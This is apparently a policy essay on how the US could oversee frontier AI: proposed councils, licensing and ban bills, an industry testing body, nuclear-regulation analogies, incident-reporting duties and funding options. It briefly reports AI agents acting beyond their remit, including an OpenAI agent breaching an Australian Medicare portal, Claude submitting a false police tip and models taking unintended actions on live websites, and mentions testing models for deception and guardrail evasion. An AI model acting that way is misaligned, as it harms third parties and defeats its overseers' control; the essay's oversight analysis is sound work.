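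Trump came close to creating an advisory body on 29 September, when he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump suggested that about ten people could "watch over the whole enterprise" and called the accord "morally binding." Such a group could ask to see an auditor's findings, but a company could legally refuse.

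President Biden went further in 2023 and ordered developers to report the safety tests of their largest models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industries important to defence. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so a council that wanted regular reports for many years would need Congress to require them by law. Congress would have to word the law carefully, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain how they defined hate speech and misinformation. The court found that this requirement probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. A duty to tell officials what a model did, and when, should be much easier to defend.

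Investigators want subpoenas because a company can answer every question on a form and still leave out an important email. A Senate committee would have an advantage over a joint committee in enforcing them. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to make a private company comply, so senators don't have to wait for the Justice Department to prosecute. The law covers the Senate's own committees but does not mention joint committees. Extending it to the committee that Slotkin or Van Hollen wants would probably take another law.

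In July Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department's national laboratories test advanced AI models directly. The laboratories would check whether the models reveal sensitive nuclear information, evade their safety guardrails or behave deceptively. Only developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to provide access, and the department would report to Congress every year for seven years, according to the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The announcement mentions no penalty for refusing access.

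If a developer refused them entry, the inspectors would probably need a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need one when an owner turns them away. It has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, but AI development is unlikely to count as one of them yet. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem because plant operators accept inspection as a condition of their licences. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every operating plant.

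Regulators in other industries routinely order companies to correct faults. The federal road safety agency can make a carmaker recall cars with dangerous brakes, and an AI regulator could similarly order a developer to fix a weakness in a model or restrict it to vetted customers. But this works only for models that run on computers the developer controls. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy, and no order to the company will get the copies back. For those models at least, a regulator can exercise control only before release.

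### Plans that go beyond a council

The Sanders-Casar bill would require licensing from the start and ban artificial superintelligence. The new department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. Developers would have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They would also need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. The penalties include forced dissolution, known as the "corporate death penalty." Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare the bill's 20-year maximum prison term with existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

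The bill's pause on advanced AI would end only when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A president who liked the pause could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. That threshold is now low, since OpenAI's GPT-4 probably exceeded it in 2023.

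The bill's definition of superintelligence is broad too. One version covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." The best models on sale in late 2026 arguably do that already. The new department might have to start by deciding which existing products were illegal, and the bill would then require it to supervise their destruction.

Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced. Casar said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. Some of the developers' employees agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told Cappelletti that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely result of the present course.

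The doubters include people who want regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave the sponsors credit but thought "a more measured approach" was necessary, Roll Call reported. Others object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The Trump administration sees AI as a race with China and does not want a new regulator. In early September, Howard Lutnick co-hosted a G20 meeting that endorsed principles advising governments against creating new AI-specific regulators, according to Forkast.

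Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, favours an independent agency modelled on the NRC, which licenses each reactor and can fine its operator or order a shutdown. A similar AI agency could approve a very powerful model if the developer showed that it was safe, whereas the Sanders bill would ban superintelligent systems however well they did in tests. The weak point of Khanna's idea is the agency's independence, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* probably lets the president fire the heads of any new agency with such powers.

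Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would give the job to a body that is mostly outside the government. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms pay for and that regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that developers voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States, wherever they were made, though less capable models would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

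Hassabis wants the tests updated perhaps every quarter, which a private body could manage more easily than an agency that has to consult the public on every rule. His plan won unusually wide support from competitors. Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei and Altman also want outside testing before release, and they and Hassabis have all proposed bodies that could limit access to models the bodies considered too dangerous, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis hoped to have his body running by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

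Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, and in July Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Claims Journal reported that nobody had yet settled what the body would test, how it would be funded or what the SEC would do. The administration also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The September accord is much weaker than Hassabis's proposal, though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

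An executive order could have set up only the voluntary stage. FINRA can discipline brokers because a 1938 law allows the industry to police itself under the SEC. Even so, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI standards body that could keep a company out of the American market would need a law authorizing it and a government agency to make the final decision.

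The most detailed criticism comes from two former government AI officials and a technology policy specialist, in an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the FINRA model as a reasonable choice but think that bad design could ruin it. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crash. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but they warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. They would let companies pay for shared testing tools but not fund the people who define what "safe" means. Public-interest institutions would do the testing.

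They also point out that developers now decide, one release at a time, what outsiders may see. They would tie funding and access together in multi-year agreements that also cover models developers use only internally. This seems the most urgent of their proposals, because an evaluator that sees only what a developer chooses to show it may never find out what it has missed. Steele (2026) is more sceptical of the whole model. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, he argues from the history of financial regulation that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

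### Did regulation stifle nuclear power?

Opponents of licensing often cite the NRC as a warning. In Executive Order 14300, Trump blames the agency for holding back nuclear power. According to the order, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation.

Those numbers don't show how much of the decline the regulator caused. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors, many of them before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributed most of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules and poor productivity on site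 each caused some of that. The two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, had their licences by 2012 but opened about seven years late, largely because of problems with design and construction.

Regulation probably did make reactors slower and more expensive to build, and the same delay would hurt an AI developer much more, because a model may be out of date within a year, whereas a reactor can earn money for 60. A two-year review, which is quick by nuclear standards, would amount to a ban. AI developers also face closer foreign competition. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July that rivalled more expensive American ones, David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots," partly by pushing for government approval of models, Claims Journal reported. A fixed limit on reviews, like Hassabis's 30 days, would meet much of this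 objection, provided the regulator had enough staff to finish on time.

### Who has the knowledge

After 1945 the federal government owned most of the laboratories and the secrets, so it knew more about atomic energy than any company it might regulate. Congress let private companies build power reactors in 1954, and those companies started from technology the government had largely paid for. AI developers, by contrast, train their models with private money, keep the methods and weights as trade secrets, and employ most of the people who understand them.

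This is the main difference from the nuclear case, and it affects nearly every power a council might have. In 1946 Congress could get information by instructing an agency, but now it has to place duties on companies, which can insist on a warrant or sue if officials reveal their trade secrets. The JCAE could also put pressure on the AEC by rewriting its annual bill or holding up a nominee, which no committee can do to a private company such as Anthropic.

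Scholars were already debating the comparison between AI and nuclear technology before the 2026 proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concluded that this history can be useful even where the technologies differ greatly, for example as a warning about failed policies.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of these chips, which come from very few suppliers, so a regulator could at least find out who was able to train one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think efforts to restrict powerful AI to a few approved organizations will fail, because the knowledge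 is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse.

The two views can be reconciled, because access to chips is a fairly good guide to who can build the most capable model this year but a poor guide to who will be able to match it in three years. The nuclear precedent therefore supports close inspection of a handful of frontier developers. It gives much less support to the idea that a government could keep an AI capability out of circulation for decades, as it did with bomb materials, despite some failures.

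The nuclear comparison is most misleading on safety standards. Engineers could calculate a safe temperature limit for a reactor's fuel. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science" of assessing a general-purpose model, and that a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model. They propose that the regulator certify a developer's continuing checks instead of a single test result.

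On secrecy, however, nuclear history is a better guide than finance, because testing a frontier model, unlike examining a brokerage firm, might uncover a new way to attack a power grid. The atomic energy law treated information about weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance what the public, the developer and people with security clearances may each see, because they expect secrecy to spread where its limits are undefined.

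### "Fully and currently informed," applied to companies

Congress could use the wording of the 1946 act and require frontier developers to keep a council "fully and currently informed" about their most capable models. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show what this duty would have to cover.

In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable." In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police objected to the two-month delay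 in detecting and reporting it, according to the Fortune article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Two state laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, as The Paypers noted in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The table counts both limits from the day of each incident, assumed to be the last day of the month.

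| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | June | July |
| Officials learned of it | September | About two months later |
| Deadline after 15 days | 15 July | 15 August |
| Deadline after 72 hours | 3 July | 3 August |

Both disclosures came weeks after even the slower deadline. But neither delay was necessarily illegal, and the New York law would probably not have changed that if it had already been in force. In California the 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, and for part of those two months Anthropic apparently did not know about the tip. SB 53 also covers only a "critical safety incident," which mostly means death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A false tip or an intrusion that hurt nobody would probably not qualify under this definition, which New York largely follows.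 A developer that did report to California would notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, which would not have to tell the Australian government or the Philadelphia police.

A federal reporting duty would therefore have to be broader as well as fast. It should cover any unauthorised action by a model on someone else's computer system, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and require the developer to tell both the system's owner and the council. It should also require developers to check their logs regularly, because otherwise the company that looks least carefully will have the least to report.

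The JCAE understood "currently" to also cover decisions that were still open. For a developer, that would mean telling the council about a plan to train a much larger model or to let agents use the live internet during tests. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites (described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). A council that had known about the practice in the spring could have asked what would stop a model from submitting a form to a real police department.

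Developers might respond to a reporting requirement by sending the council too many trivial reports, or by not writing down anything they might have to disclose. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Congress could similarly protect a developer that reported an incident promptly and punish one that hid it. Minor incidents could go into a log for the council's staff to read, with 72-hour notice required only for intrusions and other serious cases.

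Someone in the executive branch would also have to receive the reports and act on them. CAISI is the natural candidate, although it has no legal foundation of its own. Rep. Trahan's office has published an outline of a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would establish the center and define "critical safety incident" in federal law.

### The people who would read the reports

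Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, but their staff need security clearances, which often take many months. Staff also need secure rooms to read in. If the national laboratories tested models for nuclear risks, anyone reading the detailed results would probably need a further clearance for restricted data. A council that started hiring in January 2027 might not have a fully cleared staff until late that year.

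A security clearance is not enough to protect trade secrets. Executive branch employees commit a crime if they reveal a company's confidential information without authority, but that law does not cover members of Congress, and the Constitution protects whatever they say in debate. A senator could read a developer's training methods aloud in the chamber without being prosecuted. Developers will resist handing over such material unless the council offers more than a promise of confidentiality. Council staff could read the most sensitive records at the company or in a national laboratory, without keeping copies. This would also make the council a less attractive target for spies.

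The hardest people to find would be those who can tell whether a developer's account is true. They would have to read an agent's logs, design tests the developer had not seen, and recognise when a reassuring average hid a few alarming results. An AI council could borrow some experts from the national laboratories, as the JCAE did from the AEC, but most of the people it needs work for the developers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest paying for students' education in return for government service, as the intelligence agencies do. They also want evaluation to become a career of its own rather than a step towards a job at a frontier developer.

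The proposal to revive the Office of Technology Assessment is meant to give Congress some of this expertise permanently. Congress created the office by law in 1972, and it opened in 1974. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised it. Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that the office gave lawmakers a good source of information other than the industry. He adds that six of the largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

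The office could be useful on secret and politically awkward subjects. In 1984 it published the physicist Ashton Carter's study of President Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space. Carter, who had seen classified material, concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon wanted the study withdrawn. The office asked outside experts to review the study and then stood by it.

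Its main weakness was slowness. A full report often took more than a year, and some arrived after Congress had voted. At that pace, a study of one AI model would be out of date when it was published. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, has also had a science and technology team since 2019, so a revived office would have to avoid repeating that team's work. The revived office would be better suited to questions that change slowly, such as how to measure deception in a model or what a licensing system would cost. A smaller group on the council's own staff could handle incident reports as they arrived.

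Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment would be easier than creating most of the bodies in the 2026 plans, because Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 law that created it. But the office had no power over private companies. If it came back in its old form, its analysts would still need a committee with subpoena power, or a law like the one Jacobs and Maloy propose, to see a model that its developer did not want to share.

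## Paying for the council and for research

The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million in its last full year, and Congress closed it by ending its funding. A standing AI council could end the same way, even with strong legal powers, so its supporters need to consider who could cut off its funding.

The council's staff would be cheap by federal standards. Sixty specialists at a full cost of $300,000 each would come to $18 million a year, and the Helsinki Commission operates on roughly $3 million. Research by universities and laboratories could easily cost hundreds of millions, and after *Buckley* an executive agency would have to award the grants. The council would close if it lost its staff budget, but if it lost only its research budget, it would stay open and have to rely on studies that the developers had paid for.

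A council inside Congress would have one advantage in getting its staff paid. The president must forward Congress's request for its own budget unchanged, although he can veto the final bill. An executive council would need the White House budget office to approve its request before Congress saw it.

### How the AEC's money moved

Federal spending takes two steps. An authorization is a law that permits a programme, often up to a stated amount, and an appropriation is a law that provides the money. The two amounts can differ greatly. In 2022 Congress authorized $18.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in fiscal 2027, the budget year that began in October 2026. The Trump administration requested about $4 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

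The 1946 act authorized the AEC's work permanently, so at first only the appropriations committees had regular control over its budget. The JCAE usually took the AEC's side against them. The Congressional Research Service found that in one dispute the JCAE won a compromise only by keeping the Senate in session until dawn, a day before adjournment. In 1954 Congress began to require authorization for the AEC's new buildings and land. It widened the requirement in 1957 and extended it to all the agency's activities in 1963. From then on the JCAE could rewrite the whole programme every year, though the appropriations committees still had to fund it.

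The AEC spent roughly half a billion dollars in fiscal 1950 and about $2.6 billion in fiscal 1960, which was nearly 3 per cent of federal spending that year. Most of the money went to buying uranium, running the production plants and building weapons. Research got a smaller share, and the AEC's own employees did little of it. The agency owned the national laboratories but paid contractors to run them, including the University of California at Los Alamos and the University of Chicago at Argonne. It also paid for research on university campuses, at first largely through the Navy's research office.

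In 1947 the GAC advised the AEC to make rebuilding Los Alamos its first priority and to concentrate reactor work at Argonne. The commissioners agreed, to the dismay of staff at the rival laboratory at Oak Ridge.

### A promoter that was also the regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from accidents. The same five commissioners did both. In 1961 they gave the regulatory staff a separate director, but he still reported to them.

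Research on reactor safety suffered badly from this arrangement. A reactor needs an emergency supply of water in case a broken pipe lets the normal coolant escape. In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC contractors in Idaho tested such a system on a small model, and most of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The result called for more research, though it did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model was far smaller than a power reactor. But the AEC division that paid for safety research also developed new reactors, and its director, Milton Shaw, cared most about a type that would produce more fuel than it used. Laboratory scientists complained that he cut their safety work and discouraged them from discussing awkward results.

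The AEC opened hearings on its emergency cooling rules in January 1972, and several of its own researchers testified that the rules were too optimistic. Dixy Lee Ray, who became chairman in 1973, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned.

Congress then split the agency. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 gave licensing and safety to the NRC, and the laboratories, weapons work and reactor development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration. The split was partly about safety, but after the oil shock of 1973, President Nixon and many members of Congress also wanted one agency for all energy research. That would have been hard to build around an agency that also licensed reactors.

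The 1974 act also gave the NRC its own research office so that it could check what companies told it. Congress evidently thought a regulator could do research. The AEC's trouble came from having to make the industry succeed while paying for studies that might have slowed it down.

CAISI already has a mild version of this problem. Its budget request for 2027 includes $11 million to evaluate AI systems for weaknesses and threats to national security. But according to the House Science Committee, the stated purpose of the whole increase is to speed up innovation and the "global adoption of American AI." An office with that goal has a reason to keep quiet about a serious flaw in, for example, OpenAI's newest model.

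A council that judges AI products could safely pay for research on how to test them and leave research on more capable AI to the NSF or the Energy Department. The two kinds of research overlap, since work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. Even so, it would help if nobody at the council had to show Congress each year that the industry was growing.

### The 32 billion dollar target

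The best-known spending goal for AI comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and has little to do with safety. In *Winning the Technology Competition*, part of its 2021 final report, the commission urged the government to double spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. It also proposed a National Technology Foundation that would take bigger risks than existing agencies in turning science into engineering.

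Schumer and three Senate colleagues, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, endorsed the $32 billion in their 2024 roadmap and wanted to reach it "as soon as possible." They asked for emergency appropriations to fill the gap. Their priorities included chip design, robotics, prize competitions, NIST's testing work and the unit that became CAISI. Congress did not pass a package close to that size.

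The table compares the commission's schedule, worked backwards from $32 billion, with figures from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research and totals agencies' spending on it.

| Fiscal year | Commission's schedule | Federal AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion spent |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.0 billion enacted |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion requested |
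| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.8 billion requested, including defence agencies |

In 2023 government spending was not far below the target, but after that the target kept doubling while spending barely changed. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the $3.3 billion for 2025 as money invested, but NITRD lists the same sum as a request, so actual spending may have been lower. The last row, from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), includes the Pentagon, so the civilian part must have been smaller still.

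The administration's 2026 request would have cut the NSF's computing research from about $2 billion to $836 million. Congress did not accept the proposed cuts in full, and gave the foundation $8.75 billion for all its work that year, slightly less than the year before.

In July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects in the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The mission mostly uses AI to speed up other kinds of science, so the total overstates progress towards the target. The same day, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

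Even $32 billion would have been small compared with private investment in AI, which CSIS put at more than $109 billion in 2024. The government has no prospect of outspending developers, so its money would do the most good funding work they have little reason to pay for, such as tests that might keep their products off the market.

### CAISI's budget

Very little federal money goes to testing AI. For 2026 Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for AI and $10 million for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. The explanatory statement, as quoted by the budget news service Federal Budget IQ, set the $55 million as a minimum but gave CAISI "up to" $10 million, so NIST could have given the center less without defying Congress. ABC News put the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

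The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*. The House Science Committee gives the new total as $27 million; the difference seems to be about $1 million of routine adjustments. The request would also pay for 34 new AI staff at NIST, but it would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-time projects that members of Congress had added for 2026, but NIST's own laboratories would lose money too.

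In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the center harder to abolish but would not by itself provide any money.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money, ABC News reported. The company may sincerely want better testing, but its lobbying puts the center in a slightly uncomfortable position, because OpenAI is one of the companies the center tests.

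### Six ways to pay

| Source of money | Existing example | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | CAISI | Congress, every year |
| Multi-year fund or endowment | Harry S. Truman Scholarship Foundation | Congress, by passing a new law |
| Fees on the regulated | NRC | Congress, which still sets the agency's budget |
| Membership dues | FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator | The members, if they are free to leave |
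| Levy on revenue or computing | Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet access | Congress, or the agency that sets the rate |
| Private gifts | Foundation for the National Institutes of Health | The donors |

**Annual appropriations** keep a council answerable to elected officials and require no new funding mechanism. But Congress often passes its spending bills months late, which makes it hard for the council to promise three-year research contracts. A committee chair who dislikes a report can also retaliate through the council's budget within a year.

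A multi-year fund avoids the yearly vote. The NSF is receiving $50 million a year in 2026 and 2027 from a fund that Congress set up in 2022 to train workers for the chip industry. An endowment goes further. The Truman Scholarship Foundation pays its costs mainly from the interest on a trust fund held in government bonds. At 4 per cent interest, a council would need an endowment of $675 million to produce the $27 million requested for CAISI, which is a lot to ask of Congress at once.

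Congress can take back even money it has already provided. It used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead to shield it from political pressure, but in July 2025 it took back $1.1 billion. The Senate needed only a simple majority, because a special procedure rules out a filibuster. An agency's own head can also cut off its funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual appropriation, but it has to ask for each payment. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, announced that he would not ask for the next one.

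The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget through **fees**, though Congress still decides how much it may spend. It charges about $300 an hour to review applications and more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor. But fees can give companies a regular chance to bargain with their regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, under a law that Congress has to renew every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how fast it will work. Fees are also better suited to an agency that issues licences. As long as CAISI's tests are voluntary, charging for them would mainly give developers a reason to stay away.

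**Membership dues** let a body operate without money from Congress. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which pay according to their income, staff and trading. It depends little on any single firm's dues, and a firm that leaves generally cannot keep dealing with the public. The AI standards body that Demis Hassabis proposes might have half a dozen large members. If one supplied a quarter of the budget, its threat to leave would be serious, at least while membership was voluntary. The multi-year commitments that Nguyen and colleagues propose would make that threat harder to carry out.

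In 2002, Congress created a better way to fund the oversight of auditors. The board that inspects accounting firms gets most of its money from the companies whose accounts those firms check, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. The equivalent for AI would be to charge large business customers, who want reliable models and have less reason than developers to want lenient tests.

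A **levy** is a compulsory charge that does not depend on a licence or a membership. Telephone companies pay a share of their interstate revenue into the Universal Service Fund, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's power to set the rate. The rate has risen from about 6 per cent in 2000 to more than 35 per cent because the revenue it applies to has shrunk. A levy on computing would charge developers by the number of chips they use or the size of their training runs. Unlike a levy on revenue, it would cover a company that kept its best model for internal use and sold nothing. Universities would need an exemption, and Congress would have to keep adjusting the rate as chips improved.

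Congress can also hold back money that a dedicated fund has already collected. The Crime Victims Fund takes in federal criminal fines, but Congress limits what it may pay out each year. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposes releasing $1.95 billion and says it is worried about the fund's health.

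**Private gifts** are the quickest funding to arrange. The administration's October package of more than $6 billion for science brought together agencies, companies and philanthropies, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026). Agencies generally need legal authority to keep donations, and Congress has created several foundations to collect gifts for them.

Donors to a research foundation can have a stake in the results. Alcohol companies pledged most of the money, through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for a $100 million trial of whether moderate drinking protects the heart. In 2018 the NIH stopped the trial after finding that its own staff had courted the companies and that the design was likely to favour alcohol. Philanthropists can also have financial interests in AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who pays for much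 of the independent research on AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic.

### What a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise

A levy of 0.1 per cent raises $10 million, the most that CAISI could get in 2026, from every $10 billion of revenue. The table uses revenue for 2025, the latest full year. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are approximate, and both companies have grown quickly since.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Levy at 0.1 per cent | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million |
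|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $403 billion | $403 million | 40 |
| Meta | $201 billion | $201 million | 20 |
| OpenAI | $13 billion | $13 million | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | $5 billion | $5 million | 0.5 |
| Total | $622 billion | $622 million | 62 |

The total would be 62 times CAISI's budget and 23 times the requested $27 million. But Alphabet and Meta would supply 97 per cent of it, mostly from advertising revenue, and they would reasonably ask why a company's payment for AI oversight should depend on its advertising sales. If the levy covered only AI sales, OpenAI and Anthropic would have owed about $18 million between them, less than the requested $27 million. Google would then have to work out how much of its search revenue came from AI, and would have an incentive to choose a low figure.

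A percentage levy also brings back part of the AEC's problem, because the council's income would rise whenever the industry's did. Congress could avoid this by setting the council's budget first and dividing the cost among the companies in proportion to their revenue. For a budget of $27 million, these four companies would pay about 0.004 per cent of their revenue, and Alphabet's share would be roughly $17.5 million.

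Any of these levies would need a law. The Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House, so senators who wanted a levy would probably need a House member to introduce it.

### Grants at arm's length

The NSF is the obvious body to award research money if the aim is to keep politicians and companies away from it, but the agency no longer has much independence from the White House. It still uses outside reviewers, normally at least three for each proposal. A board of scientists is also supposed to oversee the agency and approve its largest awards, but Trump dismissed all 22 members in April 2026, and the House Science Committee noted that every seat was still empty in early July. An executive order of August 2025 also requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants.

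Congress has also interfered with research funding. In 1948 the AEC let the National Research Council, a private scientific body, choose the young scientists who would receive AEC fellowships. The following year members of Congress discovered that one of the fellows, a physics student doing unclassified work, was a communist. Congress used the AEC's next appropriation to require an FBI investigation of every fellow, and the National Academy of Sciences, the council's parent body, refused to run most of the programme on those terms.

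The Health Effects Institute in Boston has kept a better balance since 1980. It studies how air pollution affects people's health, and for most of its history the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have each paid about half of its core budget. A committee of scientists, not the funders, selects the research, and a separate committee reviews the results before publication. When the industry attacked a Harvard study in the 1990s that had linked fine particles to early deaths, the institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main finding. Either funder could still stop paying, but would have to do so openly.

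An AI version could work in five steps:

1. Congress appropriates several years of money and defines the purpose broadly, for instance research on detecting deception in models.
2. The companies add a compulsory contribution to the same pool, without a seat on any committee.
3. The standing AI council publishes its research priorities but never sees the individual applications.
4. Scientists with no shares in a developer, and no application of their own in that round, judge the proposals.
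5. An executive agency pays the institute a single large grant, and the institute pays the researchers.

The last step exists because of *Buckley*, and it is also the weakest, because an appointee could refuse to renew the large grant. Congress could require the agency to publicly explain a refusal, and it could stagger the payments so that a refusal did not end projects halfway through.

Finding disinterested reviewers would be as hard as finding disinterested members for an expert committee. A lottery could reduce each reviewer's power, because reviewers would only decide which proposals were good enough, and the winners would be drawn at random from those. The British Academy already awards its small grants this way. A lottery might lower quality only slightly, because there are usually more good proposals than money to fund them. The NSF's director told Congress in 2021 that the foundation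 was funding only half of the proposals worth funding. The foundation expects the share of proposals it funds to fall from 18 per cent to 7 per cent under the 2027 budget request.

As well as money, the companies should contribute computing time and access to their frontier models, which the institute would allocate among researchers. Otherwise, a developer could refuse access to a scientist whose last paper had embarrassed it, even if the new research was funded. Developers could have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to repair a dangerous weakness before publication, but no right to stop the paper.

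## Confidence-building measures between states

A confidence-building measure is a limited step between states, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that lowers the risk of misreading each other without limiting what either may build. States began using such measures in the Cold War, and *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) suggests them as one way to manage the risks of military AI. The United States cannot inspect Chinese data centres or require Chinese developers to report accidents to it, but the two governments can agree to tell each other certain things.

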